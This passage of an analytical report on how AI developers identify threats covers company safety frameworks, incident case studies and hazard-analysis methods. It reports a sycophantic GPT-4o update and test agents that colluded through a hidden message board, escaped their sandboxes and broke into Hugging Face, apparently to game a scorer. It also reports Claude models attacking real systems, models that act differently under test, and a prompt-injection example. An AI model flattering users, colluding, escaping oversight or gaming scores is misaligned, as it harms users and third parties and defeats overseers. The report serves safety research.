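| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Amazon scored highest on searching for unknown risks because of a short passage in its framework, which describes a network of internal and external red teamers as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues took this as a sign of awareness but not a commitment to search, and gave Amazon 10% for internal red teaming and 10% for external. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks scored highest overall, got zero here.

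Companies could improve on most criteria by copying each other. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would score only 10% on unknown risks, because no company has a good practice to copy.

In its first framework, OpenAI provided for a "dedicated workstream" to identify new categories of risk and described its own list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". A later version dropped the emphasis on unknown unknowns, and Stelling and colleagues write that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept that emphasis.

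Several companies score higher on identifying new risks after release. Meta's 63% reflects both a process for spotting new risks in models already in use and a way to act on what it finds. The zeros in the other column therefore do not mean that a company ignores new risks altogether. But monitoring after release finds risks only once the public is already using the model.

The frameworks also seldom explain why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying their exclusions. Cohere, which scored 10%, says it leaves out risks from autonomous or self-replicating AI because research on them lacks mature methods and clear threat models. A company that applied this reasoning consistently would exclude every risk that is known but poorly understood.

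### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks commit companies to do. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because its framework did not mention the practice and the company might have stopped doing it. Companies may also do less than they promise. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

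A zero therefore means that the company has made no public promise that outsiders can hold it to, not that nobody there is looking. The gap between what companies promise publicly and what they do may widen under the European code, because a provider could carry out the open search that the code requires and report it to the AI Office while its public framework still scored 0%.

The ratings also apply only to the versions scored. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the third version, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They note that the new version moved away from promises to pause development unilaterally. That change concerns how Anthropic responds to risks it has already found, so it gives no reason to expect a different score for finding unknown risks. Scoring the revised frameworks on the same criteria would show whether the scores have changed,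 and other researchers could do this because the scoring rationale is public.

The scorers had some stake in the result. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is one of only three that scored above zero for unknown risks. Several scorers had also helped write the proposal that the criteria came from. Neither fact explains much of the pattern, because nine companies scored zero for not mentioning the practice, which readers can check in the frameworks themselves.

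### Lists that share a source

Nine of the twelve companies track two to four types of risk, mostly from the four that the European code specifies, which include cyber-attacks and loss of control. If a dozen organisations had searched separately and all found these risks, their agreement would be fairly good evidence that no other risk as serious was easy to find.

But they did not search separately. The companies could read the same research and each other's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also give credit to frameworks that cover the main risks in the literature, and cite the paper on the MIT repository as an example, so a company could raise its score by taking risks from the repository. This might well improve its framework, but the resulting agreement with the repository would not be independent evidence that either list is complete.

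The repository's own sources have a similar problem. Slattery and colleagues followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which tends to turn up documents whose writers had read each other's work. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, presumably because some writers had studied cases of it and others had seen it on an earlier list. Their agreement can mislead, just as agreement between two analysts who use the same threat library can.

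None of the three surveys measured how much the lists copy from one another. A researcher could do this at least for the repository, by using its page references to trace the most common risks back through the citations and counting how many documents had evidence of their own. A risk that appears in forty documents might rest on five or even one separate observation.

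## Incidents and the lists in force when they happened

Surveys of frameworks and benchmarks can't show whether a missing entry ever mattered. That requires taking an incident and looking for the threat in the lists people had at the time. The threat may not have been on any list, or it may have been listed but never tested for. It may have been listed as a single item when the harm came from a combination. Or the company may have seen signs of it in testing and gone ahead anyway.

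Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have unusually full public accounts, mostly from the companies responsible, but they are not a representative sample. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

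### A model that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

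OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account published on 2 May, describes the checks before launch. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Other evaluations measured maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

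None of these checks tracked sycophancy, yet OpenAI knew about the risk. Staff had discussed it "for a while", and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the research had not become part of the launch process, so the failure was mainly that nobody tested for a listed threat. Public threat libraries would have been a weaker reminder. The MIT taxonomy, as the AI Incident Database describes it, has an area for problems in human-computer interaction, but a team could consider that heading without thinking of sycophancy.

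The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because people often like flattery, so the flattery may well have improved the score. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, so training and testing both favoured answers that pleased people in the moment.

The update also combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. But OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, and a test for sycophancy at that stage could have caught the problem even if nobody had predicted how the changes would interact.

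The closest thing to a warning came from the least formal check, in which experts at OpenAI spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, which had good scores, despite these impressions, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

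Open-ended testing therefore found something, but the testers couldn't say clearly what it was. A checklist entry for sycophancy might have helped, since a tester asked directly whether a model flatters people can give a more useful answer than "it feels off". It is hard to say how much weight the original remarks deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless.

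Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The new evaluations should catch this failure if it returns. The promise could also help with a problem that has no evaluation yet, if managers act on vague complaints even when the metrics look good.

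### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. Agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

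Someone had already listed the main elements of the incident. The European code had named collusion between AI systems as a source of risk a year earlier. OpenAI had published work a decade before on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

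In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Each of these looks manageable alone. An agent with an impossible task would normally just fail, and OpenAI trains some agents to work together.

Nobody seems to have worked out what collusion would look like in this setting. OpenAI writes that its network controls were meant to address risks including uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network. These all concern a model's contact with the outside world rather than agents' contact with each other, though they are only examples and OpenAI may have had a longer internal list. The agents left each other messages on an internal service they shared for installing software.

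Even with "collusion" on the list, a team might have missed the threat. It could have answered in good faith that the agents had no way to communicate, just as the STRIDE team in the earlier experiments wrote that repudiation was not a problem. To find the threat, someone had to doubt that the agents were isolated.

By July, however, people at OpenAI no longer had to imagine it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report give this sequence:

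| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
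| 4–5 July | The service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and added restrictions |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |

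The answer therefore depends on the date. At the start of May, collusion was on the threat list, but apparently nobody had modelled it for these tests. By the end of June, staff had seen agents communicating and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI also accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

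After late May, a better threat library would probably have made little difference, because the people who decided to restart the tests needed to hear what colleagues had already seen. The evidence for this is mostly OpenAI's own account, since METR's investigation did not cover the events in training. METR's figures also have limits, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

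OpenAI already had monitors that look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weaker evidence of what the earlier version would have caught.

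OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule could work even for an unlisted threat, as long as the monitor detects that something is wrong.

### A connection that should have been closed

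On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplies such tests. Claude was asked to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did. When Claude came across real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

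OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws to get out, while Claude used an open path. Anthropic regards its own case as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misconfigured connection is one of the most common errors in computing. It was also clear beforehand that a connection would matter, because the test instructions told Claude there wasn't one.

A checklist with a single item might well have prevented these breaches, if it had required the team to try to reach an outside website from the test machine and not to start if the attempt succeeded. Like the items on a surgical checklist, this check confirms something the team already knows it needs. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

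If the item had read "Is the environment isolated?", both companies would presumably have ticked yes, since neither knew about the open connection. The item needed to tell someone to test the connection.

Anthropic could not have learned how its models behave when they reach real systems by checking the connection. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real, reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison, because the models were doing different exercises.

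The earliest breaches dated from April, but Anthropic found them only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing old test records on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. OpenAI's disclosure had the same effect as a new entry in a threat library. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it quickly found incidents that had been in its records for up to three months. This is good evidence that a specific entry helps people find the threat it describes, but it doesn't show whether the review would have found anything else.

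### How many incidents fit no category

Other researchers have sorted hundreds of incidents into risk categories. The share that fits no category is often zero, so it may not show how much the lists miss.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 incidents recorded between May and November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. All of them fitted his taxonomy, but 61% went under "Misuse" and another 27% under "Unreliable Outputs", and few incidents would fall outside headings this broad. Huwyler published the taxonomy in the month the sample ended, so the result can't show that it would have helped anyone foresee the incidents. He still recommends it to auditors as a "definitive" checklist for completeness.

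*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports a similar result for OWASP's top ten threats to AI agents. Each of the 451 incidents within OWASP's scope received at least one of the ten codes, and 350 received more than one. The other 36 of the 487 records, about 7%, were out of scope and had no matching code. Most were perception and planning failures in non-generative systems.

Gaps are easier to see when researchers let the incidents change the categories. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined two earlier lists of harms and compared them with 499 reported incidents. The resulting list had 41 harms, and only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was a harm they had not found in earlier work. For example, several magazines received so many poor submissions written by AI that they stopped accepting work online.

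The causes fitted much less well. Li and colleagues had started from an earlier list of engineering failures, but many incidents came from the way people used a system that was working as designed. They had to add causes of this kind, which contributed to about 300 of the 499 incidents. Malicious use alone contributed to 198. Malicious use is a familiar category, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

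Other studies also found missing categories:

- *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) started with an MIT taxonomy of safeguards, which researchers had built from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. After comparing it with responses to real incidents, they added four new categories to the original four. These are categories of safeguards, not threats, but the MIT taxonomy shares a weakness with many threat libraries in drawing only on published literature.
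- *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) added 222 workplace incidents to thousands of risk scenarios from a language model. The researchers started from a taxonomy of generative AI risks by Li and others and made new categories for whatever did not fit, finishing with 15 main categories and 44 subcategories.
- *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database and other sources for security threats missing from MITRE's ATLAS. The resulting catalogue includes at least nine cases from the database, one of which endangered human life.

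One catalogue contains enough detail for a rough estimate of how often new kinds of incident appear, though none of these results gives the share of incidents that an unsuspecting team would have missed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents with AI agents into 38 classes by setting and root cause, and 14 of those classes contain a single incident. By Good's formula, the chance that the next incident belongs to a new class is about 14 ÷ 199, or 7%. This is probably too low if agents are spreading into new settings. The mix of incidents is changing, since those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026.

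### What incident databases leave out

Public incident databases depend on people reporting what happened, and Li and colleagues expect sensational, easily understood cases, such as deepfakes of well-known people, to be overrepresented. Companies have little incentive to report problems they find during development, and employees who use AI against their employer's rules have good reason to hide it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' public filings, adds that the databases are skewed towards large companies in the English-speaking world.

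Slow harms are also likely to be missing. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking or a growing dependence on a chatbot has no particular date on which someone would report it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, has never had more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year, but that doesn't show that AI seldom affects jobs or the environment.

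According to MIT, only 2% of the incidents in the tracker arose before deployment. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic breaches both happened during tests, which outsiders normally can't see. A company that set its priorities by the tracker's figures would have paid little attention to its own test environments.

The share of incidents attributed to each threat can also differ between collections, so a team could rank the same two threats in opposite orders depending on which collection it consulted. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, puts 18% of its incidents under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 12% under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In the MIT tracker, fraud makes up 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. That is roughly 27% of all its incidents, which leaves at most 8% for cyberattacks and every other malicious use.

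*Replication of Agentic Security Events* covers 199 incidents, and the root cause behind prompt injection accounts for 82 of them, more than any other cause. But 89 of the 199 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, only two were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. A library of known attacks, such as ATLAS, would be a poor guide to those 62.

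The low incident count doesn't mean libraries should drop prompt injection. Some successful attacks may go unnoticed or unreported. The count may also be low partly because prompt injection is on so many lists that companies have learned to defend against it. Incident counts can't show whether a threat is rare or well controlled.

### Labels added after the event

Categorising an incident afterwards is much easier than foreseeing it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments, an explanation Anthropic had already published. Anyone trying to foresee the breaches before July would have had to think of the open connection without that explanation.

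An incident may also match a listed risk only loosely. *Whose Risks Count?* treats an incident as covered if the company had disclosed a risk of the same type, even if the filing described nothing like what happened. Fewer incidents would count as covered if they were compared with the text of the filings. Likewise, the Hugging Face attack fits under "multi-agent risks" in hindsight, but that heading does not suggest that agents might leave each other messages in a service for installing software.

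*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that categories overlap, so reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The sycophantic update could count as a reliability failure, a mental health threat or a human-computer interaction problem. The list looks more complete if any of these headings counts as a match than if a team had needed one particular heading to think of the threat.

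Language models now do much of the work of classifying incidents. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a model-based system that has classified 1,600 incidents. The system began as what Mylius (2025) called a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), researchers had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes some random errors, but if the model misreads a report the same way each time, the label will still be wrong.

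A fairer test would use a list from before the incident. Researchers would give that list and a description of the system to people who had not heard of the incident, and see whether they wrote down the threat. They would also have to count the other threats those people wrote down, because if the right one was among 500, a team with a week for testing might never have reached it.

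## Methods that find threats without a list

A team that wants to find threats missing from its library has to start from something else. Safety engineers start from the design of a system, or from a harm they want to prevent. People who assess AI can also start from what a model does in tests, from records of how customers use it, or from the people it affects. Most of these methods still involve a list, but usually one of prompts or categories rather than threats.

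### Guidewords applied to a refund

Engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for chemical plants. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a team looks for ways in which a process could deviate from what its designers intended. A study goes roughly like this:

1. The team draws the system and picks one flow, such as liquid in a pipe or data between two programs.
2. Someone states what the flow should carry, how much of it and when.
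3. The team applies a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "late", and describes the deviation it suggests.
4. If the deviation is credible, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.
5. The team repeats this for every guideword and every flow.

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples lets its chatbot pay refunds of up to £50. The chatbot reads the customer's message and the order record, sends an instruction to a payment service, and gets a confirmation back. A manager sets the limit, can switch refunds off, and receives a weekly report. A HAZOP of the four data flows might produce these deviations, among others:

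| Guideword | Flow | Deviation | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Confirmation | The chatbot hears nothing back | The payment service is slow, so the chatbot tries again and pays twice |
| More | Refund instruction | The refund exceeds what the customer paid | The chatbot overlooks a discount |
| Less | Order record | Part of the order is missing | The database returns only the first ten items |
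| As well as | Order record | The record contains more than facts about the order | A customer has typed an instruction to the model into the delivery note |
| Other than | Refund instruction | The money goes to the wrong order | Two orders have similar numbers |
| Late | Refund instruction | The refund arrives after the customer's bank has already returned the money | The customer disputed the payment while waiting |

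The guideword "as well as" leads to the malicious delivery note, which the team in the first example found with the help of an ATLAS entry. Anyone who already knows about that threat will find it easily, so the table shows how guidewords work but doesn't measure how often a team would succeed with them.

Guidewords are also a list, but a guideword such as "as well as" applies to a chatbot as much as to a pipe, so it doesn't go out of date when people build a new kind of system. The team still has to think of the threats, and a team that stops at the last guideword may be just as overconfident as one that stops at the last entry in a threat library.

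The analysis takes longer as the diagram grows. Four flows and six guidewords make 24 prompts, which take two hours at five minutes each. With the same guidewords, a product with 50 flows would take 25 hours.

HAZOP's main weakness is that it looks for deviations from the intended design, so it can miss harm that the design itself causes. Suppose the manager tells the chatbot to offer store credit before money, and the chatbot is so persuasive that customers accept credit when they are owed cash. Every flow carries what the designers intended, so no guideword applies. Ziosi and colleagues also note that general-purpose AI is hard to analyze with methods that engineers built for bounded, predictable systems. The team can specify the right amount for a refund much more easily than what a model should write in every conversation.

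### Controllers that act on the wrong picture

Leveson and Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for complex systems in which accidents can happen without any part breaking. A team using STPA treats the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which keeps some process within safe limits. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. In the shop, the manager controls the chatbot, and the chatbot controls refunds.

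The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as the shop paying money it doesn't owe or customers not getting money they are owed. It then describes hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One hazard here is that the chatbot pays refunds nobody is owed. The team then restates this hazard as a constraint that the system must not pay such refunds.

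Next, the team draws who controls what and what information each controller gets back. This diagram would include the shop's phone staff, who can also pay refunds. The team then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe action | The chatbot pays a refund | The manager switches refunds off |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action when it is needed | A customer who is owed money gets none | Refunds stay on while a trick for getting them spreads online |
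| Taking the action when it is harmful | The chatbot pays a refund that phone staff have already paid | Refunds go off during a product recall |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot pays before the returned goods arrive | The manager acts on Monday, after a weekend of false claims |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a single event | Refunds stay off for a week after the problem has gone |

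Finally, the team works out why a controller might do each of these things. The chatbot might pay a second refund because refunds made by phone reach the database only overnight. The manager might leave refunds on because the weekly report gives the average refund, which hardly changes if hundreds of people falsely claim ordinary amounts. In both cases, everything works as designed, but a controller's picture of the situation is wrong.

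The HAZOP found neither problem because its diagram showed only the data for a single refund, with no phone staff and no manager. A team that had drawn the weekly report as a flow and applied "late" to it would probably have thought of the weekend of false claims. So part of the difference between the methods comes from what people draw. An STPA team, though, could easily miss the database that returns only ten items, since nothing before the last step draws attention to the contents of the order record.

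STPA can also catch the chatbot that talks people into store credit, but only if the team has listed this as a loss. Listing the losses is the first step, and it is harder for AI than for aircraft. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to AI, notes that people have traditionally used it where they agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. There is no such agreement on whether a customer who chats to a shop's bot every night for company has suffered a loss. If the team leaves that off its list, the later steps will not add it.

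*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI and identifies eight hazards. One of its constraints is that if a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A constraint like this raises the question of who is responsible for noticing the mismatch, which a list of dangerous capabilities might not.

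The best figure on the effort STPA takes and the results it produces comes from outside AI. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers at Google spent five months part-time on a pilot study of service reliability. They found defects and estimated that finding them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and it does not show whether the engineers would have found the same defects with HAZOP.

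*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* presents STPA as filling gaps that HAZOP and other older techniques leave. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey that also proposes an extension of STPA, calls STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems. It also notes that other researchers have instead adapted HAZOP to systems that learn. These are plausible opinions from people who work on STPA. A fair test would try both methods with several teams on the same system and count what each team missed.

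### What-if sessions and working backwards

Many teams can't spare five months, but they can use the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator combines general prompts such as "timing" and "amount" with questions that begin "what if". For the shop, someone might ask what happens if a customer requests a refund one minute before the deadline, or if a thousand customers request one at once. The group can discuss the system as a whole instead of going through every flow, so a session may take only an afternoon.

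SWIFT's results depend heavily on who attends, and the method has no step that would reveal who is missing. For example, a group of software engineers without a support worker may never ask what customers write in delivery notes.

A fishbone diagram starts from a harm and works backwards, with the harm as the head of the fish and the possible causes as its bones. If the harm is that a customer's home address appears on a public website, the causes might include the chatbot emailing it to a stranger, or an employee pasting the order into a different AI tool to write a reply. Neither a HAZOP nor a control diagram of the shop's own chatbot would include that other tool. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend the technique when people are very uncertain about where a harm might come from, but say it is poorly suited to risks that arise from feedback, such as companies racing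 each other.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives similar advice. A team should begin with what it wants to protect, including users' safety and their trust in the system, and decide what the system must never do. It should also study the system as people really use it, because the design documents are simpler than the product. Microsoft includes accidents as well as attacks. For example, a user might treat a guess as expert advice or assume that a safeguard exists.

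Working backwards from a harm takes little effort and can uncover causes far from the model, but the team has to think of the harm first. Microsoft concedes that nobody can anticipate every misuse. Its advice is sensible but isn't accompanied by a trial showing how much more a team finds by following it.

### Starting from what the system can do

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their aspect-oriented hazard analysis for general-purpose AI, where a team can't simply list the intended uses. Assessors go through four kinds of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act), and the areas of life in which it could do harm. Each kind divides into narrower groups, and the most detailed level contains example hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues say these examples are only illustrative and that assessors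 must add hazards for their own system.

For the shop, one affordance is the chatbot's ability to send emails. The assessors would examine it in several ways:

- In *bottleneck analysis*, they keep everything else the same and suppose that this one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system. The chatbot might be able to write to any address, thousands of times an hour.
- In *competence-incompetence analysis*, they consider harm from the system doing something well and harm from it doing something badly. A competent chatbot could talk people into store credit by email, while an incompetent one could send an invoice to the wrong customer.
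- In *aspect interaction analysis*, they combine the aspect with others. Email plus access to the order database could expose every customer's address.

They then trace each threat step by step from the aspect to the harm, or backwards from the harm to the aspect. Before moving on to the next aspect, they write down why they think they have examined this one enough. This is useful because it gives reviewers a reason they can challenge, which they don't get from a team that stops because it has run out of cards.

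The analysis of competence includes hazards from systems that do exactly what somebody wanted, the main kind that HAZOP misses. Wisakanto and colleagues expect these hazards to cause larger harms than plain failures, and consider them harder to predict because ordinary tests check whether a system meets its specification.

The method's designers still encourage assessors to take ideas from threat libraries. For instance, an assessor might use an entry on phishing in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary cyber-attacks, to think of phishing emails that an AI would write. The designers also warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples provided, and that the method cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns.

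The evidence so far is limited to expert opinion. Reviewers from high-risk industries praised how the method breaks down complex scenarios and works in both directions, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. At the time of the paper, the tool was an early spreadsheet in initial user testing. None of this shows that assessors find more threats with it than with a deck of threat cards. A full assessment is also expensive because it needs specialists from several fields, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that it may be impractical for small organisations or urgent decisions. They offer lighter versions that cover only broad groups of aspects, which presumably miss more threats.

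### Watching what models and users do

Open-ended red teaming relies on trying the system out, unlike the methods so far, which rely on people imagining what could happen. A tester might play an angry customer, notice that the chatbot becomes more generous each time it apologises, and vary the complaint to see how generous it gets. The staff who felt that OpenAI's flattering update was slightly off were doing an informal version of this. Few companies publicly commit to this kind of testing before a launch.

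Testers can find behaviour that nobody has a theory about. But as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a failed attempt to make a model do something doesn't show that it can't, and testers often can't tell whether they have tried hard enough. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Testing takes skilled people a lot of time, and they still may not behave much like real customers.

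Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates much of this work. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as an AI agent that discovers wrongdoing at the company where it works. One model then interacts with the model under test over many turns, playing both the users and the tools. Another model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, so people can read the most worrying ones first. In Anthropic's pilot, some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

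Running a few hundred conversations this way is much cheaper than paying people to hold them. However, researchers write both the situations and the list of behaviours to score. A model could do something strange that scores low on every item, and then nobody would read the transcript. A team can reduce this problem by reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts.

After release, a company can look at how people use its model. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and uses a model to name each group. Analysts can then see unexpected uses without reading private conversations. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Someone checking conversations one by one would have had no reason to object, because no single conversation broke the rules.

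The method's great advantage is that analysts don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. But it needs a lot of traffic. Clio also leaves out very small groups of conversations to protect privacy, and a new threat is likely to appear first in those groups. The method could also miss slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because each conversation may look harmless on its own.

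### Real and simulated stakeholders

People affected by a system may know things that can't be learned from its developers or logs, but finding these people and paying for their time is difficult. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used data from eight 105-minute workshops in which 45 AI practitioners who used companion chatbots listed the chatbots' risks without a starting list. The practitioners identified 244 distinct risks, or about three per person-hour.

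Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could help identify risks. They started with five roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asked a model who else the chatbot might affect, then whom those people would add, and so on. Each role became an agent that listed risks and passed them to other agents through a "small-world" network, in which most links connect agents with related roles and a few connect different groups. The researchers then prioritized risks from agents that bridged groups, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist.

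They compared this with a single model answering one prompt and with several agents that had no such network. Five AI ethics experts rated the risks for plausibility, severity and other qualities, and separately rated their novelty on a scale from "checklist-like" to imaginative. The table converts all ratings to a five-point scale.

| How the models generated risks | Overall quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
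| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents, no designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Random network, with added roles | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, with added roles | 3.99 | 3.48 |

Adding roles made more difference than using a small-world network. With only the original five roles, the small-world network scored about the same as a single prompt. Adding roles raised its novelty score by 1.12 points, while replacing a random network with a small-world one raised the score by 0.26. A team without software could also add roles by asking each person it consults who else the system might affect.

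The novelty scores can't show whether the models produced any new risks, because Zhou and colleagues scored a model's risk only if it matched one of the 244 that the practitioners had already listed. A risk that none of the 45 practitioners had thought of got no score. The scores therefore measure how well the models reproduced the practitioners' less obvious ideas. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched anything the models produced, though the researchers compared each risk with just the five most similar outputs.

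A high novelty score also did not mean that a risk was missing from existing lists. The highest-scoring risk, from the simulated parent, was that people might rely on the chatbot so much that it harms their social lives. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already documented this harm.

In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams read a report with risks from the practitioners, and six read one with risks from the network. Each team then used a technique called the Futures Wheel, listing the chatbot's consequences, the consequences of those, and a third layer that followed from the second. Teams with the network's report listed 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' report. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first layer, so the whole difference came from the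 second and third layers.

These numbers are encouraging, but 11 teams is a small sample, and a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. The wording of the risks might also explain part of the result. The network's risks were mostly full sentences, such as "The chatbot might miss signs that a user is in danger or crisis", while some of the practitioners' risks were as brief as "Possibilities of scams". A concrete event makes it easier to say what would happen next.

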